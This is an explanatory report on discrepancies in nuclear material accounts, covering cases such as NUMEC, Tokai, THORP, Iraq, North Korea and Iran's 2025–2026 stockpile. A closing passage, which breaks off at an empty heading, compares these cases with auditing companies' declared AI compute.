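Several plants have had gaps in their accounts that were many times larger than a significant quantity. The cause can be a real loss, material stuck in equipment, a biased measurement or a bookkeeping error, and sometimes nobody identifies it.

Only two of the plants described here, both at Tokai in Japan, were under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The others were in the United States, Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons and do not have to accept such safeguards. The cases in those three countries show how well operators and national authorities kept their own accounts, not how well the IAEA checked them.

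### Missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) opened a uranium plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in 1957. According to the US Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the plant mainly converted low- and high-enriched uranium hexafluoride gas into uranium dioxide and other materials. Most of the uranium belonged to the US government, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, checked the accounts.

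The most detailed official account of the case comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO (1967) traced the problem to a 1955 AEC policy. The AEC set no definite standards for companies' uranium accounts because it assumed that companies would look after material that was valuable and that they had to pay for if lost. It also assumed that criminal penalties would deter theft. In 1962 AEC staff found that NUMEC could not trace losses to particular parts of the plant and had taken no physical inventory between March 1961 and May 1962. The AEC suggested improvements and praised NUMEC's progress after short visits, but found similar problems in its next detailed survey.

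The missing uranium was discovered when NUMEC had to close a contract. In 1962 the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory had hired it to make coated particles of uranium carbide for a nuclear rocket engine. NUMEC received about 1,013 kg of uranium-235 for the job and delivered 713 kg in finished product, so it had to return about 300 kg. In September 1964 the AEC took an inventory and found 88 kg less uranium on this contract than the books showed. Processing was still going on, and the AEC postponed the audit and later cancelled it. When AEC staff took another inventory in April 1965, they calculated a loss of 53 kg of uranium-235, worth about $735,000. NUMEC rejected the figure because the inventory did not include uranium trapped in about 700 used air filters.

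In November 1965 the AEC examined the whole plant and found that NUMEC had lost 178 kg of uranium-235 since 1957. Known causes, such as discharges into sewers and chimneys, could explain 84.2 kg, although some of that was an estimate. The other 93.8 kg was unaccounted for. If all of it was highly enriched, it amounted to nearly four significant quantities.

Published accounts of the case give very different amounts because they cover different periods and do not all subtract the known losses:

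| Uranium-235 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 53 kg | Westinghouse contract, AEC inventory of April 1965 |
| 67 kg | Westinghouse contract, final shortage |
| 93.8 kg | Whole plant to October 1965, without known losses |
| 178 kg | Whole plant to October 1965, including known losses |
| 260 kg | Whole plant to December 1966, including known losses |
| Over 300 kg | Highly enriched uranium missing from 1957 to 1978 |

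The last figure comes from Roger Mattson, a former official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It includes years when the plant had other operators.

Measurement error alone probably does not explain the 93.8 kg gap. The plant had received roughly 15,000 kg of uranium-235 by then. At a well-run uranium fuel plant, the IAEA glossary's figure of 0.3% would give an uncertainty of about 45 kg on that amount, even if none of the errors cancelled from one year to the next. The gap is about twice that. But NUMEC was not well run, and its stock included mixed scrap that nobody could sample properly, so the true uncertainty could have been much greater.

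### Process loss or theft

Investigators first looked for uranium that NUMEC had thrown away. In the autumn of 1965, the company dug up two pits where it had buried contaminated waste, while AEC staff watched. It recovered about 7.4 kg of uranium-235 from its buried waste, and an estimated 2.2 kg more was in the soil under one pit. That was only about a tenth of the unexplained amount.

In a letter of December 1965, which GAO reproduced, NUMEC offered its own explanation for the about 55 kg then missing on the Westinghouse contract. The company had never made this product before, and the work was extremely dusty, so it thought up to 30 kg might have been lost in the process.

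The rest of the explanation concerned scrap. NUMEC recovered uranium from many customers' scrap without fully cleaning the equipment between batches. It then divided the recovered uranium among the customers, assuming that the process had lost 1.5%. When it later kept two large batches separate, it lost 4.1% of one and about 3.0% of the other. At a loss rate of 3.5%, it would have lost about 36 kg of the 1,020 kg of uranium-235 in its earlier scrap contracts, instead of the 15 kg it had declared. NUMEC argued that Westinghouse uranium had probably made up the 21 kg difference and gone back to the government under other contracts. Together with the 30 kg of dust and other losses, that would explain 51 of the 55 kg.

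There is good evidence that NUMEC mixed uranium from different jobs. Under the Westinghouse contract it returned more uranium than it had received, but with 67 kg less uranium-235, so it must have included uranium of lower enrichment from other jobs. In 1964 the AEC had also found more uranium on some scrap contracts than the company was responsible for.

However, mixing explains only why the shortage appeared on this contract, because crediting one customer's uranium to another does not change the plant's total. To explain the 93.8 kg, NUMEC still had to rely on real process losses that it had not measured, and its figure of 30 kg was a guess.

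GAO could not explain the shortage from the records. Foremen collected the slips for movements of material inside the plant, but some slips were never entered in the ledger. Supervisors had also destroyed many production records, apparently by mistake, during a clean-up while workers were on strike in early 1964. NUMEC eventually spent about $928,700 to settle the shortage on the contract, which protected the government financially but did not help locate the uranium.

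The AEC found no evidence of diversion but said it could not be certain that none had taken place. GAO found no evidence either. When it returned to the case in 1978, it still could not say whether anyone had diverted material, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). FBI agents told GAO that circumstantial information could lead someone to conclude that material had been diverted, but that they had no substantive proof.

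Others are convinced it was theft. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, write that the evidence available by 2010 had persuaded them that Israel took uranium from the plant, and that newly released government memoranda shed more light on the affair. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described the evidence as circumstantial in a comment quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* starts from the roughly 200 kg gap that the AEC found in 1966 between the highly enriched uranium supplied to the plant and the amount returned in products.

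The accounts do not strongly favour either explanation, because theft and processing losses would both have left the plant with less uranium than its books showed. Total losses stayed at about 1.2% of receipts while the plant's cumulative receipts grew by nearly half between October 1965 and the end of 1966, as one would expect if the losses came from processing. But the percentage includes known losses, and the AEC refused to accept NUMEC's inventory of September 1966, so this evidence is weak. The case for theft depends on information from outside the accounts.

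NUMEC had divided the plant into material balance areas but took its inventories for the plant as a whole. If it had calculated a separate balance for each area every few months, investigators would at least have known where and when the uranium disappeared. GAO thought such a system could conceivably have identified the causes. By 1965 the auditors had to explain eight years of losses with few reliable records of where they had occurred.

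### Plutonium stuck in glove boxes

WISE (1994), the newsletter of an anti-nuclear organization, reported that Japanese officials had admitted finding about 70 kg of previously unaccounted-for plutonium at a plant in Tokai that made plutonium fuel. It had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. A spokesman said the plant's operator had never expected so much to remain in the production line. The newsletter calls the site a reprocessing plant, but the equipment it describes was for making fuel.

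The 70 kg was nearly nine significant quantities. Critics said the discovery cast serious doubt on safeguards at Japanese plants. The IAEA was responsible for verifying this plant.

Finding the dust does not fully solve the accounting problem, because someone has to measure it. If the operator leaves it off the inventory list, material unaccounted for (MUF) will be about 70 kg too high. If the operator lists it, MUF may return to zero, but inspectors must check that the glove boxes contain that much. Suppose their measurement has a standard deviation of 10%, or 7 kg. An operator could remove 8 kg from the plant, list it as dust, and overstate the deposits by only slightly more than one standard deviation.

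A similar discrepancy emerged in 2009 at Cadarache, France, while workers were dismantling a closed plutonium fuel workshop. The operator, the French Atomic Energy Commission, had estimated that deposits in the glove boxes contained about 8 kg of plutonium. By then workers had recovered about 22 kg, and the operator thought the total could reach 39 kg. The French nuclear safety authority halted the dismantling because too much plutonium in one place can start an accidental chain reaction.

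This was a surplus, but it shows that the earlier accounts were wrong. If the glove boxes held 39 kg and the operator had counted only 8 kg, the uncounted 31 kg would have appeared as a loss in earlier balances, assuming the other measurements were right. An investigator at the time could not have ruled out theft without dismantling the equipment. Overcounting by the same amount could have hidden the removal of nearly four significant quantities.

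### Plutonium that bypassed the measuring tank

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plutonium extracted there since 1977 was 206 kg short, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium illicitly.

The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. Reactor operators cannot weigh the plutonium in spent fuel, so they calculate it with a computer program. Staff at Tokai first measured the plutonium after cutting up the fuel, dissolving it and filtering the solution into an input tank. The 206 kg was the total difference between the calculated and measured amounts up to September 2002.

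A working group from the government, the operator and the IAEA looked for the causes. Japan's science ministry reported the results in April 2003, in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a short paper on improvements to accounting at the plant:

| Cause | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Stuck to discarded pieces of metal fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Radioactive decay before the fuel reached the input tank | 29 kg |
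| Washed from filters into liquid waste without passing through the input tank | 106 kg |
| Remaining difference | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory had developed a neutron detector to measure plutonium on the cladding, and it revealed 12 kg more than the accounts had included. Decay still contributed to the discrepancy because the operator had begun excluding it from the shipper/receiver difference only in 1994, and nobody had corrected the earlier figures.

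The largest amount of plutonium was in the waste. When staff washed the filters, undissolved residue containing plutonium went straight to the waste tanks. Improved analysis found 94 kg of plutonium in those tanks, and another 17 kg had already gone to a plant that turns waste into glass. The total is 110 kg after rounding. Of this, 4 kg had passed through the input tank and was already in the accounts, leaving 106 kg that was not.

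The plutonium never reached the input tank, so a more accurate instrument there would not have found it. A MUF calculated from the tank's measurements would also have left it out. The comparison with the reactor operators' figures was useful because it started from a point before the input tank, even though those figures were only calculated, not measured.

The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, but more than seven significant quantities. The ministry considered this reasonable given the measurement and calculation errors, and said that the IAEA had confirmed the corrected figures. Random errors should largely cancel over 25 years, so a difference of this size suggests a persistent bias. The reactor calculation is a likely source, and the ministry named it as one of the main causes of the original discrepancy. The ministry had divided the other 147 kg between specific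 errors, but it did not do this for the 59 kg.

The government told reporters that the revision resulted from a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The ministry's own paper shows that most of the correction came from finding plutonium in places where the accounts had not included it.

Independent sampling helped expose the problem. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but had no agreement with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996. In 1998 the agency told the Japanese authorities that its measurements differed from the operator's declarations. The operator then improved its sampling and analysis, and Japan corrected the accounts in 2003.

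The IAEA concluded throughout that nobody had diverted plutonium. The ministry's paper cites other safeguards that supported this conclusion, including inspections, seals and cameras, checks on the plant's design, and visits to look for undeclared activities. The accounts alone could not have justified the conclusion while 206 kg was unexplained. The ministry also admitted that the correction had taken too long.

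### A leak that looked like an accounting problem

At Sellafield in England, a leak caused the gap in the accounts. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and piped the solution to tanks where staff measured it. One of the pipes broke, and solution collected on the floor of a heavily shielded cell that nobody could enter.

Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The operator learned of it on 20 April 2005, at least eight months after it began. On average, 20 kg of plutonium leaked into the cell each month, or one significant quantity every 12 days. The leak sped up in January 2005, when the pipe broke completely.

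A discrepancy in the accounts led to the discovery of a leak at Sellafield's Thorp plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, calculations in April 2005 showed a difference between the amount of material entering the plant and the amount leaving it. The figures could not show whether the cause was a measurement error, a recording mistake or a leak. The operator then inspected the cell with a camera and found the leaked liquid, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005).

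Staff should have noticed the leak much sooner. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* notes that the plant's safety case, the document that sets out why it is safe to operate, assumed they would detect any such leak within days. British inspectors partly blamed a failure to ensure that the leak detection equipment worked properly, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. They thought the pipe had most likely failed from fatigue, because a suspended tank swayed whenever its contents were stirred.

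The operator's own inquiry found that the delay also happened because people still thought of THORP as a new plant and did not expect it to leak, Modern Power Systems reports. Someone who believes a leak is impossible will tend to look for a mistake in the figures instead. A court later fined the operator £500,000, and the official investigation produced 55 recommendations and actions, according to Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report*.

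This loss was unusually large in statistical terms. In the earlier example of an 8-tonne plant with an uncertainty of 1%, an annual balance would detect a loss of 160 kg about 64% of the time, compared with 6% for 8 kg. Even so, eight months was far too long for a safety problem to go unnoticed, and it would also be too long to wait for a warning of diversion. More frequent balances would have helped only if staff had investigated unexpected results promptly.

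### Differences that build up over decades

The US government has published a balance for all the plutonium it produced or acquired from 1944 to 1994. The total was about 111 tonnes, and the difference between the books and the physical inventory was 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5%. In a later balance that ran through 2009, the difference was 2.4 tonnes.

US officials have mostly attributed such differences to inaccurate measurements, clerical errors and material stuck in pipes, filters and machines. Early weapons plants put production ahead of accurate accounting and discharged plutonium in poorly measured waste. These explanations plausibly cover most of the gap, but nobody can now trace every kilogram. The revision alone changed the difference by 0.4 tonnes, or 50 significant quantities. A balance this large can show roughly where most of the plutonium went, but it cannot rule out the theft of enough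 for a bomb.

A discrepancy can also come from misreading a number. The Department of Energy corrected the cumulative difference for K-25, a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee, from −43 kg to +113 kg of uranium-235. An earlier release had presented the figure for 1987 alone as the total for all years. Checking the figure against the records it came from would have exposed the mistake without any new measurements.

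### What caused each discrepancy

The table classifies each case by its main cause:

| Case | Amount | Main cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUMEC, to October 1965 | 93.8 kg uranium-235 | Unresolved | Whether the uranium was lost in processing or stolen |
| Tokai fuel plant, 1994 | 70 kg plutonium | Material left in equipment | How accurately anyone could measure the dust in place |
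| Cadarache, 2009 | About 31 kg plutonium above the estimate | Material left in equipment | The exact total, which was still an estimate |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, 2003 | 206 kg plutonium | Measurement bias, including plutonium that bypassed the input tank | The exact sources of the last 59 kg |
| THORP, 2005 | 160 kg plutonium | True loss from the process, inside the plant | Little, once the camera had shown the leak |
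| US plutonium, 1944–1994 | 2.8 tonnes, later 2.4 tonnes | Unresolved mixture of causes | How much belongs to each cause |
| K-25 | 156 kg uranium-235 | Bookkeeping error | The causes of the corrected difference of 113 kg |

Most of the discrepancies with a clear explanation were explained when someone examined a place that the accounts had covered badly. Workers opened glove boxes, analysts sampled waste tanks, and a camera showed the inside of a sealed cell, and the material was still there. NUMEC's investigators also dug up waste and examined scrap, but they found too little uranium to explain the discrepancy, and the records that might have shown where else to look were incomplete or gone.

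The size of a discrepancy did not reliably indicate its cause. The gap at the Tokai reprocessing plant was larger than the loss at THORP, but most of it was plutonium in the waste tanks or on discarded cladding. The smallest of the three gaps was at NUMEC, where people still suspect theft.

Explaining most of a gap does not rule out a smaller diversion. The working group at Tokai identified the causes of 147 kg of the 206 kg gap, but finding plutonium in a waste tank does not prove that nobody took a few kilograms from elsewhere. Even an uncertainty of only 10 kg in the remaining 59 kg would be more than one significant quantity. The IAEA had to rely on its cameras, seals and inspections for the part that nobody could explain item by item.

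## When inspectors tested state declarations

A plant operator usually wants to find the cause of a discrepancy in its accounts, but a state that is hiding something does not. In the cases below, item counts, measurements and operating records each helped to test a state's declarations. Evidence from outside the accounts revealed the largest hidden programme, in Iraq.

### Iraq's declared fuel and its secret programme

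Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared the nuclear material at its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The most sensitive items were fuel elements of highly enriched uranium, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors. Inspectors came about twice a year and checked the fuel against Iraq's declaration. On their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990, they found nothing missing.

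After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They learned that Iraq had spent years on a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. Iraq had also irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium from the uranium.

The accounts showed none of this because Iraq had left the uranium for this work off its list. The evidence came from intelligence, wipe samples with traces of enriched uranium, and inspectors' photographs of trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site in June 1991.

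The accounts also gave less assurance about the declared fuel than they seemed to. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from this fuel and make one bomb. It intended to do this in the months between two inspections, so the findings of the November inspection could be accurate and still give no warning. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had dissolved any of the fuel, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

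### North Korea's plutonium had the wrong age

In its initial report of May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 g of separated plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. It said it had extracted this in a single campaign in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Weighing the plutonium could confirm the amount, but not whether North Korea had extracted it as described, so inspectors also sampled waste and took wipes from surfaces inside the reprocessing plant.

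One test dated the plutonium. The isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the ratio of the two starts again from zero at each separation. After t years it is approximately:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three. At two years, measuring the ratio wrong by one twentieth of its value would shift the date by only about five weeks, so a laboratory can easily tell a separation in 1989 from one in 1990. If a wipe picks up plutonium from two campaigns, the ratio gives a date between them, so inspectors need samples from several places. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991 rather than to a single campaign.

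Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer produces plutonium with a larger share of plutonium-240. Chemical processing hardly changes that share, so the plutonium and the waste from one campaign should match. At Yongbyon they did not match, so North Korea must have had plutonium that it had not shown to the inspectors.

These tests could not show how much plutonium was missing, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram as in a kilogram. The amount depended on how much fuel the operators had removed when they shut down the reactor in 1989. North Korea said they had taken out only some damaged rods. If they had replaced the whole core, the country could have separated enough plutonium for a weapon. US intelligence agencies thought it might have enough for one or two.

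Measuring a selection of fuel rods from known positions in the reactor could have settled the question, because a rod that had been inside since the reactor started in 1986 would have absorbed more radiation than one loaded in 1989. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the core of about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set any aside. The rods still existed, but nobody could tell where each had been in the core, so the IAEA lost its best chance to reconstruct the plutonium account.

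### South Africa's enrichment records

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had made at a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria that closed in 1990. Inspectors could measure the stock to confirm that the declared uranium was there. To find out whether South Africa had kept some back, they had to estimate how much the plant could have produced over its lifetime.

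They used the plant's daily operating records and a balance of uranium-235. Enrichment splits the uranium it receives, called feed, into a product with more uranium-235 and a remainder with less, called tails. It does not create or destroy uranium-235, so:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails

For example, a plant might have received 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kg of uranium-235. If its tails contain 0.30% uranium-235, the plant could have made about 458 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. If the tails actually contain 0.31%, the figure falls to about 447 kg. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the tails changes the estimate by about 10 kg of uranium-235, or 40% of a significant quantity.

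The first calculations for the South African plant showed an apparent discrepancy in uranium-235. Inspectors then examined more operating records and studied the tails more closely. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared stock.

The method worked because the operator had kept detailed records and made them available. Inspectors could not have checked the operator's figures against the plant's stoppages and changes in operation if they had only had annual totals. The balance did not show how South Africa had used the uranium. In March 1993 its president announced that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. This changed what was known about the programme's history, but the total stayed the same because the declared stock already included the uranium from the weapons.

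### Missing drums in Libya

In March 2023, inspectors at a store in Libya that the government did not control found that drums of uranium concentrate Libya had declared were missing. Military forces in the east of the country soon said they had found the drums nearby.

A simple count is a strong test here. If ten drums are missing from a list of 1,000, a random sample of 50 entries has only a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A complete count reveals the shortage without any measurement, but it cannot show whether the remaining drums are full or when the missing ones disappeared, except that it was after the last visit.

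### Uranium that nobody had measured properly

A discrepancy in Iran took much longer to resolve. Between 1995 and 2000, Iranian scientists secretly made uranium metal at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. In 2003 and 2004, Iran declared the material from these experiments, including the uranium left in solid waste. Years later it sent the waste and some metal to its conversion plant at Isfahan, where staff dissolved both.

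Iran declared a total of 302.7 kg of natural uranium, but inspectors measured less in March 2022, according to the IAEA's February 2024 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) complained about the difference in a March 2023 statement to the IAEA's Board, *Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement with Iran*, almost a year after inspectors had found it.

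Iran sent revised accounting reports in April 2023, but the IAEA found that they did not resolve the discrepancy at the conversion plant. After more measurements there and more talks, Iran sent another set in February 2024. These reports gave a lower figure for the uranium in the waste, and the IAEA considered the discrepancy rectified.

However, the correction only moved the problem to the laboratory. The IAEA has not published the size of the gap in these reports, but a made-up example shows what happened. Suppose the laboratory listed 100 kg in a shipment of waste, and inspectors at the conversion plant measured 90 kg:

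| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment in the laboratory's accounts | 100 kg | 90 kg |
| MUF at the laboratory | 0 kg | 10 kg |
| Receipt in the conversion plant's accounts | 100 kg | 90 kg |
| Inspectors' measurement | 90 kg | 90 kg |
| Difference at the conversion plant | 10 kg | 0 kg |

The laboratory's account had balanced because of the false entry. When Iran replaced that entry with the measured amount, the account showed that the laboratory had sent out less uranium than its records required, and the shortage became material unaccounted for.

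In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the shortage at the laboratory. Iran replied in July that the uranium metal had been under IAEA seals the whole time and that nobody had done anything to it. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2024), a later report in the same series, describes the exchange.

Intact seals could show that nobody had opened the containers since inspectors closed them, but not that the contents had been measured correctly beforehand. The IAEA explained that the original balance was approximate, based on the best method then available. Dissolving the waste had allowed inspectors to measure its uranium accurately for the first time, more than 20 years after the experiments.

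In August 2024, after analysing the uranium's isotopic composition, the IAEA told Iran that the missing amount was larger than it had first thought. Such an analysis can change a balance because uranium of the wrong composition must have come from elsewhere, so inspectors cannot count it towards the missing material.

The whole 302.7 kg is only about 3% of a significant quantity of natural uranium, which the IAEA sets at 10 tonnes. The shortage matters more as a clue to past work that Iran has not declared. The IAEA later connected the uranium missing from the laboratory with undeclared activities elsewhere in Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025).

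### Traces at places that were not on the list

The evidence for those activities came largely from particles. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at three places that Iran had not declared (Varamin, Turquzabad and a location the IAEA calls "Marivan") and found processed uranium. The IAEA no longer regards Marivan as outstanding because Iran gave a possible explanation for the particles there.

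The IAEA believes Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but samples taken in 2020 still contained traces of the work. At Turquzabad, which the IAEA believes was a storage site, inspectors found natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236.

Uranium-236 forms mainly in reactors, so its presence suggests that some of the uranium had been in a reactor. The IAEA thinks containers from Varamin went to Turquzabad, but the work it believes took place at Varamin would not explain this variety of particles. At least some of the contamination must therefore have another source.

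Iran denies any nuclear activity or storage at either place. Even if the IAEA is right, particles cannot show how much nuclear material was there, just as isotope ratios could not in North Korea. The IAEA says some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown destination, while Iran says workers dismantled all of them on the site. To account for the material, inspectors would have to find the containers or reliable records of their contents.

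### Iran's stockpile on 13 June 2025

Inspectors knew much more about the uranium Iran had declared. Until June 2025 they visited its nuclear plants almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 13 June Israel began attacking the plants, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for safety by the end of the month.

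Its last estimate of the enriched uranium is for the day the attacks started. The figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the Board from June 2026:

| Uranium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hexafluoride, enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Hexafluoride, enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Hexafluoride, enriched up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
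| Hexafluoride, enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

These figures are partly an estimate, despite their decimal places. The IAEA combined Iran's declarations up to 12 June with its own earlier checks, and used the plants' past operating records to fill the gaps. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of the most enriched uranium. The other 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so even a large error in that part would hardly change the total.

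The account was therefore sound on that day. If all 440.9 kg was at 60% enrichment, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency told Iran in a letter of 30 July 2025 that verification was already overdue.

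### Missing reports and partial access

By early September 2025, Iran had sent the IAEA no accounting reports for any plant since the attacks began. It also owed the agency a special report on the bombed plants and the material in them. Without that report, inspectors do not know which cylinders Iran says it still has, which it says were destroyed, or where any of them are, so they have no current list from which to draw a sample.

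Access recovered a little that autumn and then shrank again:

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The nuclear power plant at Bushehr |
| September to mid-November 2025 | Bushehr and four undamaged facilities in Tehran |
| From 28 February 2026 | Nothing at first, after new US and Israeli attacks |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| September and October 2026 | Bushehr |

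The June visit appears in that month's IAEA report. The source for the autumn visits is Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published a condensed Persian version of the IAEA's 13 November report.

Iran pointed out in November 2025 that the IAEA had carried out 11 inspections since late August. None was at any of the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material, so counting inspections would overstate how much they verified. Inspectors could confirm that fuel was still at Bushehr without learning anything about the uranium enriched to 60%.

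That had not changed by late November 2026. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

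### How the account loses its value

Before the attacks, inspectors did not have to remeasure every cylinder at each visit. Seals, cameras and frequent inspections gave them what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the material was still what they had measured earlier. Once that record is broken, an old measurement shows only what a cylinder contained when it was measured.

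The location of Iran's enriched uranium became uncertain first, because a cylinder can be moved in hours. The IAEA had known that uranium enriched up to 20% and 60% was stored in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The images could not show whether the vehicles carried uranium, and Iran did not let inspectors in to check. By June 2026 the IAEA could no longer provide any information on the stockpile's size, composition or location.

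A better sampling plan cannot help while inspectors have no access, but the original figures are still useful because Iran will have to account for 440.9 kg if inspections resume. Checking the uranium might not take long. If it were in 18 equal cylinders, each would hold nearly 15 kg of uranium-235, and a diverter would need two for one significant quantity. Inspectors could measure 12 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two, or measure all 18.

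The bombing itself will make the balance harder to close. Suppose Iran reports that a tenth of the uranium escaped from broken cylinders or lies under rubble. That would be 44 kg, including about 26 kg of uranium-235, which is slightly more than one significant quantity. Inspectors might be unable to recover it or measure it in place, and a false claim would be hard to distinguish from a true one. The plutonium dust in the glove boxes at Tokai posed a similar problem, but workers could eventually open the boxes.

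By mid-November 2026 the IAEA had gone 17 months without verifying Iran's highly enriched uranium, against a goal of one month. The Business Times quoted its director general as writing that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The IAEA cannot tell whether any of the stockpile has been used, so his statement is not evidence that Iran has diverted any.

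Some gaps in inspectors' knowledge are permanent. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported in September 2025 that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made, or of its stocks of heavy water and uranium concentrate. Inspectors who return to a uranium store can compare what they find with an earlier measurement, but they have no total to compare with for centrifuges built without monitoring. They can count the machines they see but cannot work out how many are missing.

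On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the attacks began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran has enriched uranium since the attacks, there or elsewhere, it could use the new material to replace some it had removed from the old stock of 440.9 kg. Inspectors might then find the full 440.9 kg and still not know how much uranium Iran has.

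## Auditing self-reported AI compute records

Governments that want to supervise the most powerful AI models face an accounting problem similar to the IAEA's. Companies develop these models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and outsiders cannot see what each chip is doing. So if a rule applies only above a certain amount of computing, or compute, regulators depend on the companies' own records.

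The chips mainly do training, which sets a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both consist of arithmetic operations, and the total number of operations is a common measure of a training run's size.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have checked nuclear agreements and draws lessons for rules on large training runs. Baker concludes that the main foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that states have managed in nuclear arms control, but only with substantial preparation. Researchers would have to find affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly.

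### What an operator could declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Only uses of thousands of chips over several months would count. A much lower limit would affect ordinary consumers, because 100 high-end gaming chips have as much computing power as 33 H100s, a type of data-centre chip.

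For an imaginary company with 100,000 chips, the declarations might look like this:

| Declaration | Example | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000, each with a serial number | Find a random sample and compare the total with manufacturers' sales |
| Locations | Four data centres | Visits and satellite images |
| Chip-hours | 876 million in a year | Electricity meters on the servers |
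| Training runs | Code, data, dates and resulting weights | Repeat parts of each run |
| Total operations | 10^26 for the largest model | Calculate them from the code, or from chip-hours and speed |

Chips are easier to account for than the other things an AI developer needs. They are specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas a dataset or an algorithm is easy to hide.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The counterpart to the physical inventory listing is a confidential hardware report for each data centre, covering chips, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

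### What companies have to report now

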